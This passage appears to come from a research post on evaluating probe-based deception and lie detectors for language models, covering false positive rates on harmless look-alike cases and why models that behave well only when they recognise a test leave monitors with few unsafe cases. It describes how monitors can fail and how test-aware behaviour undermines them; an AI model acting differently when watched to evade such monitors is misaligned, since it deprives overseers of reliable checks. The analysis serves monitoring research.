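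*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines eight earlier probes using characters whose views contradict the facts. A model playing such a character writes false statements without necessarily trying to deceive anyone. According to the study, some probes presented as deception detectors were in effect trained as lie detectors. Two probes can therefore each have a "deception" AUC even though they learned to detect different things.

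Testing on safe cases that closely resemble unsafe ones reveals this kind of shortcut. Google's selected probe had an FPR of 0.7% on ordinary coding requests and 11.5% on harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The second figure appears to be 7 out of 61, which gives a 95% interval of about 6% to 22%. Even the lower end is several times the rate on ordinary requests.

If a model behaves well whenever a prompt looks like a test, the test yields few unsafe cases, and better safe cases can't solve that problem. Those few come from prompts that the model didn't recognise as tests or that told it to misbehave. The model's internal activity may also differ between an obvious test and real use, which could affect a probe more than a score based on the text alone. Running the monitor on real conversations would reveal a change in its FPR but would show little about its TPR, because the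 monitor may be the only way to find the unsafe cases there.
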